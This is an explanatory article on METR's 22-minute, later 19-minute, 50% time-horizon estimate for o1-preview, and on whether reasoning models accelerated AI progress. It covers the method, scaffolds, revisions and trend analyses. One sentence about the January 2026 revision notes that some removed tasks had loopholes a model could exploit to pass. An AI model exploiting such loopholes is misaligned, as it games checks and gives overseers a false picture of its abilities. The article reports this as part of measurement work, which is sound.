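# METR's time-horizon estimate for o1-preview and the claim that reasoning models sped up AI progress

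## How METR measures time horizons, and its first tests of o1-preview in 2024

In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, estimated that OpenAI's language model o1-preview had a 50% time horizon of about 22 minutes. Loosely, this means the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 22 minutes. The estimate appears on a graph that people on all sides cite in arguments about the speed of AI progress. Even Witkin, who criticizes the graph in *Against the METR graph*, grants that it has become a bellwether. The o1-preview point gets extra attention because it is the first on the graph from a "reasoning model", and some forecasters think reasoning models sped up progress.

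### What made o1-preview different

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, together with o1-mini, a faster model that was especially good at coding. Earlier chat models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, start answering straight away, whereas the o1 models first write out a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in which they can try an approach, catch an error and switch to something else. Users could already get a chat model to work step by step by asking it to, but the way OpenAI trained the o1 models was new. OpenAI (2024) reports that they learned to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes through large-scale reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for attempts that turn out well. A language model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

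Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave o1-preview 105 high-school and college problems from a 2023 test of GPT-4 and found a significant improvement, though the new model still often failed problems that involved spatial reasoning. Each of these problems required only one good answer, whereas METR's tasks mostly require a model to run commands, read the output and continue from there. It was not obvious that skill at such problems would carry over to METR's tasks.

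### The tasks and their human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) combined 170 tasks from three suites to build the graph.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time per task | What the tasks involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | varied software work |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | machine-learning research engineering |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | single steps of a developer's work |

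Two HCAST tasks illustrate the range around o1-preview's estimate. One, which takes people about 9 minutes, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. The other, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the conversion rules.

The SWAA tasks are much shorter. One asks which of four files is a shell script, and people answer in three seconds. METR wrote these tasks to measure older models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task that takes a person more than a minute, so METR needed very short tasks to extend the graph back to 2019. The task writers did not look at how models performed while they drafted the questions, which removes one obvious way to bias the trend.

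METR measured task lengths by timing people as they did the tasks. Kwa and colleagues use more than 800 of these timed attempts, which METR calls human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The outside contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. On HCAST they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app with a timer precise enough to measure answers that take two seconds.

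The length of a task is then the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 10 minutes and one in 40, the geometric mean is the square root of 10 × 40, which is 20 minutes; the ordinary average would be 25. Baseline times tend to cluster at the low end, with some much slower attempts, and the geometric mean reduces the influence of those slow attempts. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts model performance better. On RE-Bench, everyone got eight hours to score as high as possible, so each of those tasks counts as eight hours long.

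These lengths are not fully reliable. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no successful baseline, so its researchers estimated the time. METR also excluded failed attempts from the calculation, and on the longer tasks people often failed more than half the time. Some of those failures are weak evidence of difficulty, since the pay scheme gave contractors a reason to abandon a slow task and start another. Where the failures did reflect difficulty, leaving them out makes a task look shorter than it is, which makes the models' horizons too short.

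A smaller problem is that human completion times for tasks closer to o1-preview's range may include a lot of overhead. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

### From test runs to a time horizon

A language model by itself only produces text, so METR puts it inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, see the results and continue. The standard scaffold provides Python and the Bash command line, but METR used a slightly different one for o1-preview. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, and each agent attempts each task about eight times.

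METR then scores every attempt as a success or a failure. Many tasks are already pass-or-fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a threshold at human level. On HCAST, the threshold is the target that the human baseliners were also trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that gets most of the way to the threshold scores zero. Closely related tasks form families, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

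The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. On a chart, h is the human completion time at which the model's fitted curve crosses the 50% line, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

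The approach comes from item response theory, which test designers use to place exam questions and students on a common scale. They estimate a question's difficulty from which students get it right. METR instead bases difficulty on how long a task takes humans, so it can express the result in minutes.

Suppose h is 22 minutes and the slope β is 0.6. This slope is illustrative, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 for these suites, on a scale that implies base-2 logarithms. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

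For a 5-minute task, 22/5 is 4.4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4.4 is 2.14. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.28, and σ(1.28) is 0.78, so the chance of success is 78%. For a 2-hour task, 22/120 is 0.18, and its base-2 logarithm is −2.45. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.47, and σ(−1.47) is 0.19, so the chance of success is 19%.

That is a gentle slope, so this imaginary model fails more than a fifth of 5-minute tasks but still completes almost a fifth of 2-hour ones. By the same formula, it has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 4.4 minutes, a fifth of its 22-minute 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a gap of that size in their real data, where 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with the same 22-minute horizon but β = 1 would succeed on 89% of the 5-minute tasks and 8% of the 2-hour ones.

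### What 22 minutes does not mean

The minutes in o1-preview's time horizon measure how long tasks take humans, not how long o1-preview ran or how long it could keep working before it failed.

Models can complete some tasks longer than their time horizon, because tasks that take people the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models. For example, o1, the fuller version that followed o1-preview, completed some tasks that had taken people more than four hours, even though its horizon was under an hour.

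Time horizons also depend on whose work is timed, and METR's contractors were skilled but new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, 22 minutes of contractor work would take an insider between one and four and a half minutes. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it rests on a handful of issues, but I would expect people new to a codebase to be slower than its maintainers.

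The tasks are also tidier than most work. A program scores each one automatically, no other people or agents are involved, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, so a 22-minute office task is probably harder for a model than a 22-minute HCAST task.

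The figure may not apply outside software. METR estimated that time horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning problems. For questions about videos, the length of the video barely predicted whether models would answer correctly, so a time horizon calculated from it would mean very little.

### METR's tests before the release

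METR did not yet calculate time horizons when it first tested o1-preview, but it already had much of the rest of the method: scaffolds, a set of tasks for measuring how well AI agents work on their own, and results from people to compare the agents with. Earlier in 2024, METR had run GPT-4o on 77 of these tasks, from 30 task families. It tested the o1 models in the same general way, on multi-step tasks in virtual computing environments.

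According to OpenAI, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and its testing ended on 9 September, three days before the release. METR therefore had only six days to test o1-preview itself, as opposed to the early version.

With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already on the market. It struggled to use tools and to respond sensibly to feedback from the environment, but it seemed better than those models at writing a piece of code in one go, making plans and suggesting corrections. METR therefore built a scaffold around those strengths, in which the o1 models advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The resulting agents performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. Similar changes had smaller and mixed effects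 on other models, which suggests that the basic scaffold had limited o1-preview in particular.

METR also tried the adapted agent on seven difficult AI research tasks. The agent made real progress on two of them, which was somewhat less than the best public model achieved. Problems with the speed of OpenAI's service made that comparison imprecise.

Overall, METR found that neither o1 model exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. A few days of work on the scaffold had raised scores substantially, the agents still often failed in ways that looked fixable, and only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. METR believed that more computation when answering, or a little extra training, would improve o1-preview's performance.

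How much weight to give the word "fixable" is a matter of judgement. In its guide to these evaluations, METR recommends correcting easily fixable failures during testing, so that a clumsy setup does not hide a dangerous ability. It also warns that testers may miss limitations that a little more work would remove, or excuse real failures. The improvement from the new scaffold is firmer evidence, because METR measured it.

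Results could also depend heavily on the version of the model. OpenAI's near-final o1-preview solved 28.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from open-source projects. GPT-4o solved 33.2%, and the final version of o1-preview solved 41.4%. Outside testers had used snapshots from various stages of training, so a ranking from early September may not describe the released model exactly.

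Still, METR's later results fit the ranking reasonably well. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed V3, a Chinese chat model, level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its autonomy tasks. A few weeks later, *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put R1, a reasoning model from the same company, only marginally above V3 and slightly above o1-preview. All four performed at roughly the level of the best models of September 2024.

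## The March 2025 estimate of 22 minutes and its later revision

By March 2025 METR had applied its full time-horizon method to o1-preview. METR estimated that the model had a 50% time horizon of 22 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 5 minutes.

A 50% success rate on 22-minute tasks means roughly that the model always completes half of them and never completes the rest, rather than that it has an even chance on each one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later results for 26 models on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% or so expected if the attempts were independent.

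Repeating a task eight times therefore adds less information than it seems to, and the precision depends more on the number of tasks. To calculate a margin of error, METR randomly samples task families, then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve, repeating the process 10,000 times. The resulting 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 4.2 to 18.1 minutes for GPT-4o's estimate of 9.2 minutes and 28 to 94 minutes for the estimate of 56 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both run from about half the estimate to somewhat less than twice it. An interval of similar proportions around o1-preview's 22 minutes would run from roughly 10 to 40 minutes.

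The estimate of o1-preview's 80% horizon is even less certain. SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks take longer than 4 minutes, so METR has few tasks in between, just below that horizon.

### A scaffold of its own

METR ran most models on a standard scaffold called modular-public, in which the model writes one command at a time. Both o1-preview and o1 struggled to use tools in that setup, so METR used a scaffold called duet for o1-preview and one called triframe for o1.

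Kwa and colleagues group duet and triframe together and describe triframe in detail. At each step, the model writes a plan, then three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model scores each command twice, from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. METR had used the same basic idea of choosing among several options when it adapted a scaffold to the o1 models before their release.

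The 22-minute estimate is therefore for o1-preview combined with duet. The pre-release tests suggest that the standard scaffold would have given a lower figure. The comparison is still fair, because METR wants to know what a model can do once someone has fixed the obvious problems with its setup. If anything, o1-preview got less help than its closest rivals, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of those two and made at most minor changes for the other models. Kwa and colleagues call their results a reasonable lower bound for this reason.

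METR also describes two things that o1-preview did better than earlier models, one of which was editing files. GPT-3 got the format of its commands wrong even with explicit instructions, and GPT-4o sometimes wrote a Python script using a separate command for each line. On the same task, o1-preview edited the files efficiently every time. This example of better tool use is slightly odd, because METR had to change the scaffold after o1-preview struggled with tools.

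The other difference was in understanding the question. One task asks for the tallest building in the world in 1972. In one run, GPT-4o searched a table for the tallest building completed in 1972, while o1-preview correctly searched all the buildings that existed by then.

These are individual examples, and the paper's only count of failures covers o1, not o1-preview. Repeating an action that hadn't worked caused 12 of 31 failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures also came on harder tasks.

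### The models on either side

METR now has two sets of estimates. It calls the original set Time Horizon 1.0 and the set it released in January 2026, with a larger group of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both. These are the figures for o1-preview and the models released around it:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, 1.0 | 50% horizon, 1.1 | 80% horizon, 1.0 | 80% horizon, 1.1 |
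|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min | 6 min | 2 min | 57 sec |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | June 2024 | 19 min | 11 min | 3 min | 1 min |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 min | 19 min | 5 min | 3 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 30 min | 20 min | 5 min | 2 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41 min | 38 min | 6 min | 6 min |

Neither version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a reasoning model. In the original figures, o1-preview is only 3 minutes ahead of the June version, released three months earlier, and 8 minutes behind the October version, released a month later. In the revised figures, it is further ahead of the June version but only level with the October one. The improvement over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, is much larger, with o1-preview's time horizon more than twice as long in both sets of figures.

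Differences of a minute or two in these estimates are not meaningful. One version of METR's paper lists o1 at 39 minutes instead of 41, and the two Claude models at 18 and 29 minutes.

Larger differences may also mean less than they appear to. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time overall, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement in a model can greatly lengthen its time horizon in that range. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

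Every model in the table except o1 falls in that flat stretch. The order of the models is probably still informative. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes, and after rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's time horizons. So METR's numbers seem to track ability well, but the ratio of 22 minutes to 9 may overstate the improvement.

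### Was o1-preview above the trend?

If reasoning models were a large advance, the first one might be expected to have a time horizon above the existing trend. In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 212 days. At that rate, o1-preview's predicted horizon is an earlier model's horizon multiplied by 2^(d/212), where d is the number of days between the two releases. The release dates and decimal values below come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's original data.

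GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 with a time horizon of 5.4 minutes. o1-preview came out 548 days later, enough time for 2.58 doublings on the trend, or a sixfold increase. That would give o1-preview a horizon of about 32 minutes. Its estimated horizon of 22 minutes is roughly a third below that.

GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, 122 days before o1-preview, with a time horizon of 9.2 minutes. On the trend, the horizon would double 0.58 times in those 122 days, growing by a factor of 1.49 to about 14 minutes. o1-preview is now 60% above that prediction.

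The two answers differ because GPT-4o was far below the trend. Starting from GPT-4, the trend predicts a time horizon of about 22 minutes for May 2024, more than twice GPT-4o's, so starting from GPT-4o gives a low baseline for judging o1-preview. The best model available at the time was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 18.7 minutes. Starting from that model, the trend predicts about 25 minutes for o1-preview, slightly more than it achieved.

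Changing the doubling time doesn't resolve this. A later version of METR's paper estimates it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Across that interval, the prediction from GPT-4 is 26 to 53 minutes, which is above the 22-minute estimate, and the prediction from GPT-4o is 13 to 15 minutes, which is below it.

METR avoids choosing a starting point by fitting one line through all the leading models, but o1-preview's horizon is still uncertain. If the true horizon could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 minutes, then 14 and 32 minutes are both plausible, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model was ahead of or behind the trend.

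### The revision to 19 minutes

In January 2026, after revising its tasks, METR lowered o1-preview's 50% time horizon to 19 minutes and its 80% time horizon to 3 minutes. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed and updated tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit to pass. Of the 53 updated tasks, 26 got a new human completion time, and half of those also got a new definition.

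METR also wanted more long tasks, because newer models were completing most of the existing ones. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. The larger set soon became insufficient too, and METR now marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

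At the same time, METR moved its testing from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It still used Vivaria to run o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, because both models were about to become unavailable.

This could have raised o1-preview's estimate slightly. When METR ran the original tasks on both systems, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, and METR concluded that some models are sensitive to details such as the wording of the prompt. On the new tasks the gap nearly disappeared. For each of the three models METR tested on both systems, the two estimates were within 3 minutes of each other, so using Vivaria probably had little effect on o1-preview's estimate of 19 minutes.

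The estimate for o1-preview fell by 14%, less than the estimates for chat models of the same period. GPT-4o and the two Claude models each lost between a third and two fifths. The revision also cut GPT-4's estimate from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Extrapolating from GPT-4 with the same 212-day doubling time now gives 21 minutes for o1-preview, close to the revised 19. Extrapolating from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet now gives 14, which puts o1-preview above the trend instead of slightly below it. However, the 212-day figure comes from the old tasks. The new tasks give a shorter doubling time for models since 2023, which raises the values predicted for o1-preview.

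The drop in the 80% horizon, from 5 minutes to 3, looks more dramatic, but o1-preview didn't necessarily do worse on short tasks. METR (2026) cautions that the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its top and bottom can't move independently. If a model does better on long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon.

The published figures fit this explanation. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of the 20% horizon (the task length at which o1-preview succeeds 20% of the time) to the 50% horizon equals the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. In the original estimate, the 50% and 80% horizons are 22 and 5 minutes, a ratio of 4.4, which puts the 20% horizon at about 97 minutes. In the revised estimate, they are 19 and 3 minutes, a ratio of about 6.3, which puts it at about 120 minutes. These results are rough because the inputs are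 rounded, but the new curve seems to give o1-preview a slightly better chance on long tasks even though its 50% and 80% horizons both fell.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The mistake had affected its measurements.

### Why METR trusts the slope more than the points

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in the time horizon of any one model. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a different set of tasks would have given different time horizons, but they would all have shifted in the same direction. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for models, then its estimates for GPT-4, o1-preview and o1 are all too high.

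If the tasks made every horizon twice as long as it should be, the true figures would be 11 minutes for o1-preview and 2.7 minutes for GPT-4, but the ratio between them and the doubling time would stay the same. On the graph's logarithmic scale, the line would move down without changing slope. For the same reason, a comparison between two models on the same tasks is somewhat more reliable than their wide, overlapping intervals suggest.

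The argument only works if the error affects all models about equally, but the January revision affected them unequally. It lowered the estimates for most of the older models and raised them for several of the newer ones, with GPT-5 up by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. The slope is more reliable than the individual estimates, but it still depends on which tasks METR chooses.

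### Errors in the human times

METR also calculates its confidence intervals as if each task's human time were known exactly, even when it comes from one or two people or a researcher's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less robust.

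Random errors in the human times matter little because they partly cancel out across tasks. Including them widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more, and METR's contractors might as a group be faster or slower than the skilled professionals they stand in for. If the two groups differed in speed by as much as one person typically differs from another on the same task, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The estimate for o1-preview would go from 19 minutes to about 8 or about 44.

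ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Including them raised time horizons by between 28% and 47%, which would put o1-preview at 24 to 28 minutes. This may overcorrect, since some of those failures had little to do with the task's difficulty.

The way METR assigns tasks could also bias the estimated doubling time. METR tries to match people to suitable tasks, so the strongest contractors may have done the hardest ones. That would make the long tasks look shorter than if the same people had done every task. The newest models' horizons depend most on long tasks, so these models would be further ahead of o1-preview than the graph shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

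## Whether reasoning models made the trend faster

People who credit reasoning models with speeding up AI progress claim that time horizons began to double faster around 2024 and that reasoning models were the cause. There is better evidence for the faster doubling than for its cause, because AI companies changed several other things about how they train and run models in the same months.

### Did horizons start doubling faster?

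METR saw signs of a change before it published its graph. In its early data, which covered mostly models from 2023 and 2024, time horizons doubled about every six months. When METR used only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. Removing two models had halved the estimate, which made it a poor basis for a forecast, so METR extended the graph back to 2019.

Using the longer series, Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 171 to 249). For models from 2024 onward, the doubling time was about 104 days, which would multiply horizons by more than 11 in a year, compared with 3.3 at the long-run rate. But the faster figure was based on six models, and Kwa and colleagues found it hard to distinguish from noise. A later version of their paper added o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April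 2025. Its horizon was so far above the long-run trend that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.006).

The same paper includes a trend that looks steeper than it should, with horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubling about every 70 days. The benchmark's human times are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need. METR's own contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues from the "under 15 minutes" group. If the times for easy issues are too short, weaker models' horizons are reduced the most. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1's horizons were 51 and 39 minutes. Errors in the human times therefore explain at least part of the steepness.

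### How new tasks changed the slope

When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling times for recent years fell:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Much of the drop came from the revised tasks and not from any change in AI, since the doubling time falls even when the same two models are compared. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4. On the original tasks, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes between those models, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the revised tasks, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings, one every 148 days.

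The new doubling time since 2023 is inside the old one's confidence interval, but METR points out that this is weaker evidence that the two estimates agree than it seems. The interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR had kept 155 of the original 170, some in updated form.

The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models. It combined its original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. GPT-4's estimate fell and the newest models' estimates rose, so the points now curve upward slightly. The best straight line has the same slope as before but fits a little worse.

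A later correction slightly lowers the estimate of recent growth. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing the regularization mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR published the January doubling times before this fix. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and GPT-4 was about 6.5 doublings behind Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the January data. The correction would lengthen the doubling time between those two models by about 5% at most.

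A more basic objection is that the estimates are too noisy to show a trend over a year or two. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on LessWrong, argues this by noting that even GPT-4 and the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet have overlapping confidence intervals. In METR's original data the intervals barely overlap, with GPT-4's running from 2.5 to 9.7 minutes and Claude's from 9.5 to 34. Models also share much of the error, so it matters less when comparing them. The objection is stronger against the doubling times since 2024, for which METR gives no interval.

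Still, on both sets of tasks the doubling time is shorter for later starting years, and the revised interval for models since 2023 excludes the long-run doubling time of 196 days. Horizons probably did start growing faster, but how much faster is unclear. The recent rate is between 1.2 and 2.2 times the long-run rate, depending on the tasks and the starting year.

### METR's explanation

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues suggested "agency training" as a cause of the faster trend. Like o1-preview's training, it uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards the final results of many-step tasks so that the model gets better at carrying out long series of actions. METR's tasks mostly require that skill.

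Kwa and colleagues were unsure whether the faster growth would last, but thought it more likely that it would. Growth could stay fast if agency training lengthens horizons more efficiently than further training on text, but it would slow if companies had been making the easiest improvements first and those ran out.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January revision, argues that reasoning models gave progress a one-time boost. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of the computing power companies use for training, so they could multiply it without raising the total much. Once it takes up a large share, another tenfold increase is expensive. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. One reply notes that 80% horizons barely moved after GPT-4, rose quickly until o3 and then returned to roughly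 their earlier slope.

A one-time boost would still leave models permanently ahead of the old trend. Two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven makes horizons about ten times longer. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* takes a middle position, attributing the four-month doubling time to easy gains from reinforcement learning and from using more computation to answer, and expecting more such gains to keep the fast trend going without speeding it up again. So far the slowdown hasn't shown up in METR's overall figures, which still had a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026.

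### One line or two?

If reasoning models caused the change, they should follow a different trend from other models. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, tested this on four measures: METR's revised time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks into one score), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark.

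Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight ways of fitting a trend to each measure: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line that bends at one point, and five curves that get steeper over time. For METR's data, Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch tested how well each trend predicted later models. It fitted each trend to the early models, measured the error in the predictions for later ones, then added one more data point to the fit and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

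The two separate lines did best on three of the four measures, including METR's. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The overall pattern held when Epoch prepared the data in different ways, for example by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

However, several of the smooth curves did nearly as well, so the acceleration may have been gradual, with no sudden break. In 2026, when Epoch chose where to split the models, it also already knew which kind had done well, and a forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have drawn the second line.

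WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in the trend.

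In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the comparison for the Capabilities Index. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year, and the best models since o1-preview and o1-mini had gained 14. On the day those two came out, the reasoning trend line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, about nine months of progress at the slower rate. o1-preview scored 135.8, roughly 3 points above the non-reasoning line and 1.5 below the reasoning line. The interval for its score, 132 to 139, includes both lines, so on this measure too the case for a break in the trend depends on later models.

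### Did the change start before o1-preview?

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI seems to contradict this account. Epoch used models up to December 2025 and fitted the index with a trend that changes slope once. The best fit put the change on 8 April 2024, with the index rising about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before o1-preview's release. The same kind of test on METR's time horizons put the change in October 2024, a month after the release, with growth 40% faster from then on.

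Epoch's method may explain the early date. It required the two parts of the line to meet at the bend, so the line couldn't jump. If scores jumped in September 2024, when o1-preview came out, and then rose faster, the best-fitting line without a jump would start rising faster some months earlier. For example, the two lines in Epoch's September 2026 analysis, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model on them. A bend in April 2024 is therefore compatible with reasoning models being the cause.

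The progress of non-reasoning models in 2024 is harder to reconcile with the claim that reasoning models made the trend faster. In METR's original data, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, had an estimated horizon of 6.4 minutes, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 30 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled every 107 days without any reasoning models, almost exactly the fast rate that Kwa and colleagues had found for 2024.

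The Capabilities Index shows the same thing. The average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models combines two very different years. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5. Over the next year it rose 11 points, to 137.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, not far below the rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the increase in the first year may have been larger. But progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too.

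Epoch's comparison can't show whether non-reasoning models would have kept improving at that pace. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line stops in February 2025 and overlaps with the reasoning line for less than six months. The two slopes therefore cover different periods as well as different kinds of model. Anything else that sped up progress in 2025 and 2026 would also make the reasoning line steeper.

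The evidence for a one-off jump is better. DeepSeek released its chat model V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 25 days later. Epoch estimates that both had the same amount of initial training on text and that R1 then had further training. V3 scored 133.1 on the Capabilities Index and R1 scored 139.7, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The improvement was smaller on METR's original tasks, where the time horizon rose from 18 minutes to 27 and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. One pair of models isn't conclusive, but comparing them comes closer than the trend lines to isolating the effect of reasoning training. The comparison doesn't show whether later models improved faster.

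### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The tasks might also partly explain the rapid rise in the 2024 models' time horizons. Nearly all the progress from GPT-4 to o1-preview happened in the range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

In METR's formula, the relationship between human time and difficulty is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that is the same for every model. To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The curve beat the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures, although the improvement for most individual models was too small to be sure of.

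By one estimate, a model with a 15-minute time horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed at a task of any length than a model with a 4-minute horizon. Reaching o1-preview's level was therefore easier than increasing the time horizon by the same factor would be later.

The new curve changed the estimates most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's doubling times since 2023 and since 2024 both start from models in that range, so the starting point of the recent trends is less certain. The change could also make the 2024 rise look less impressive.

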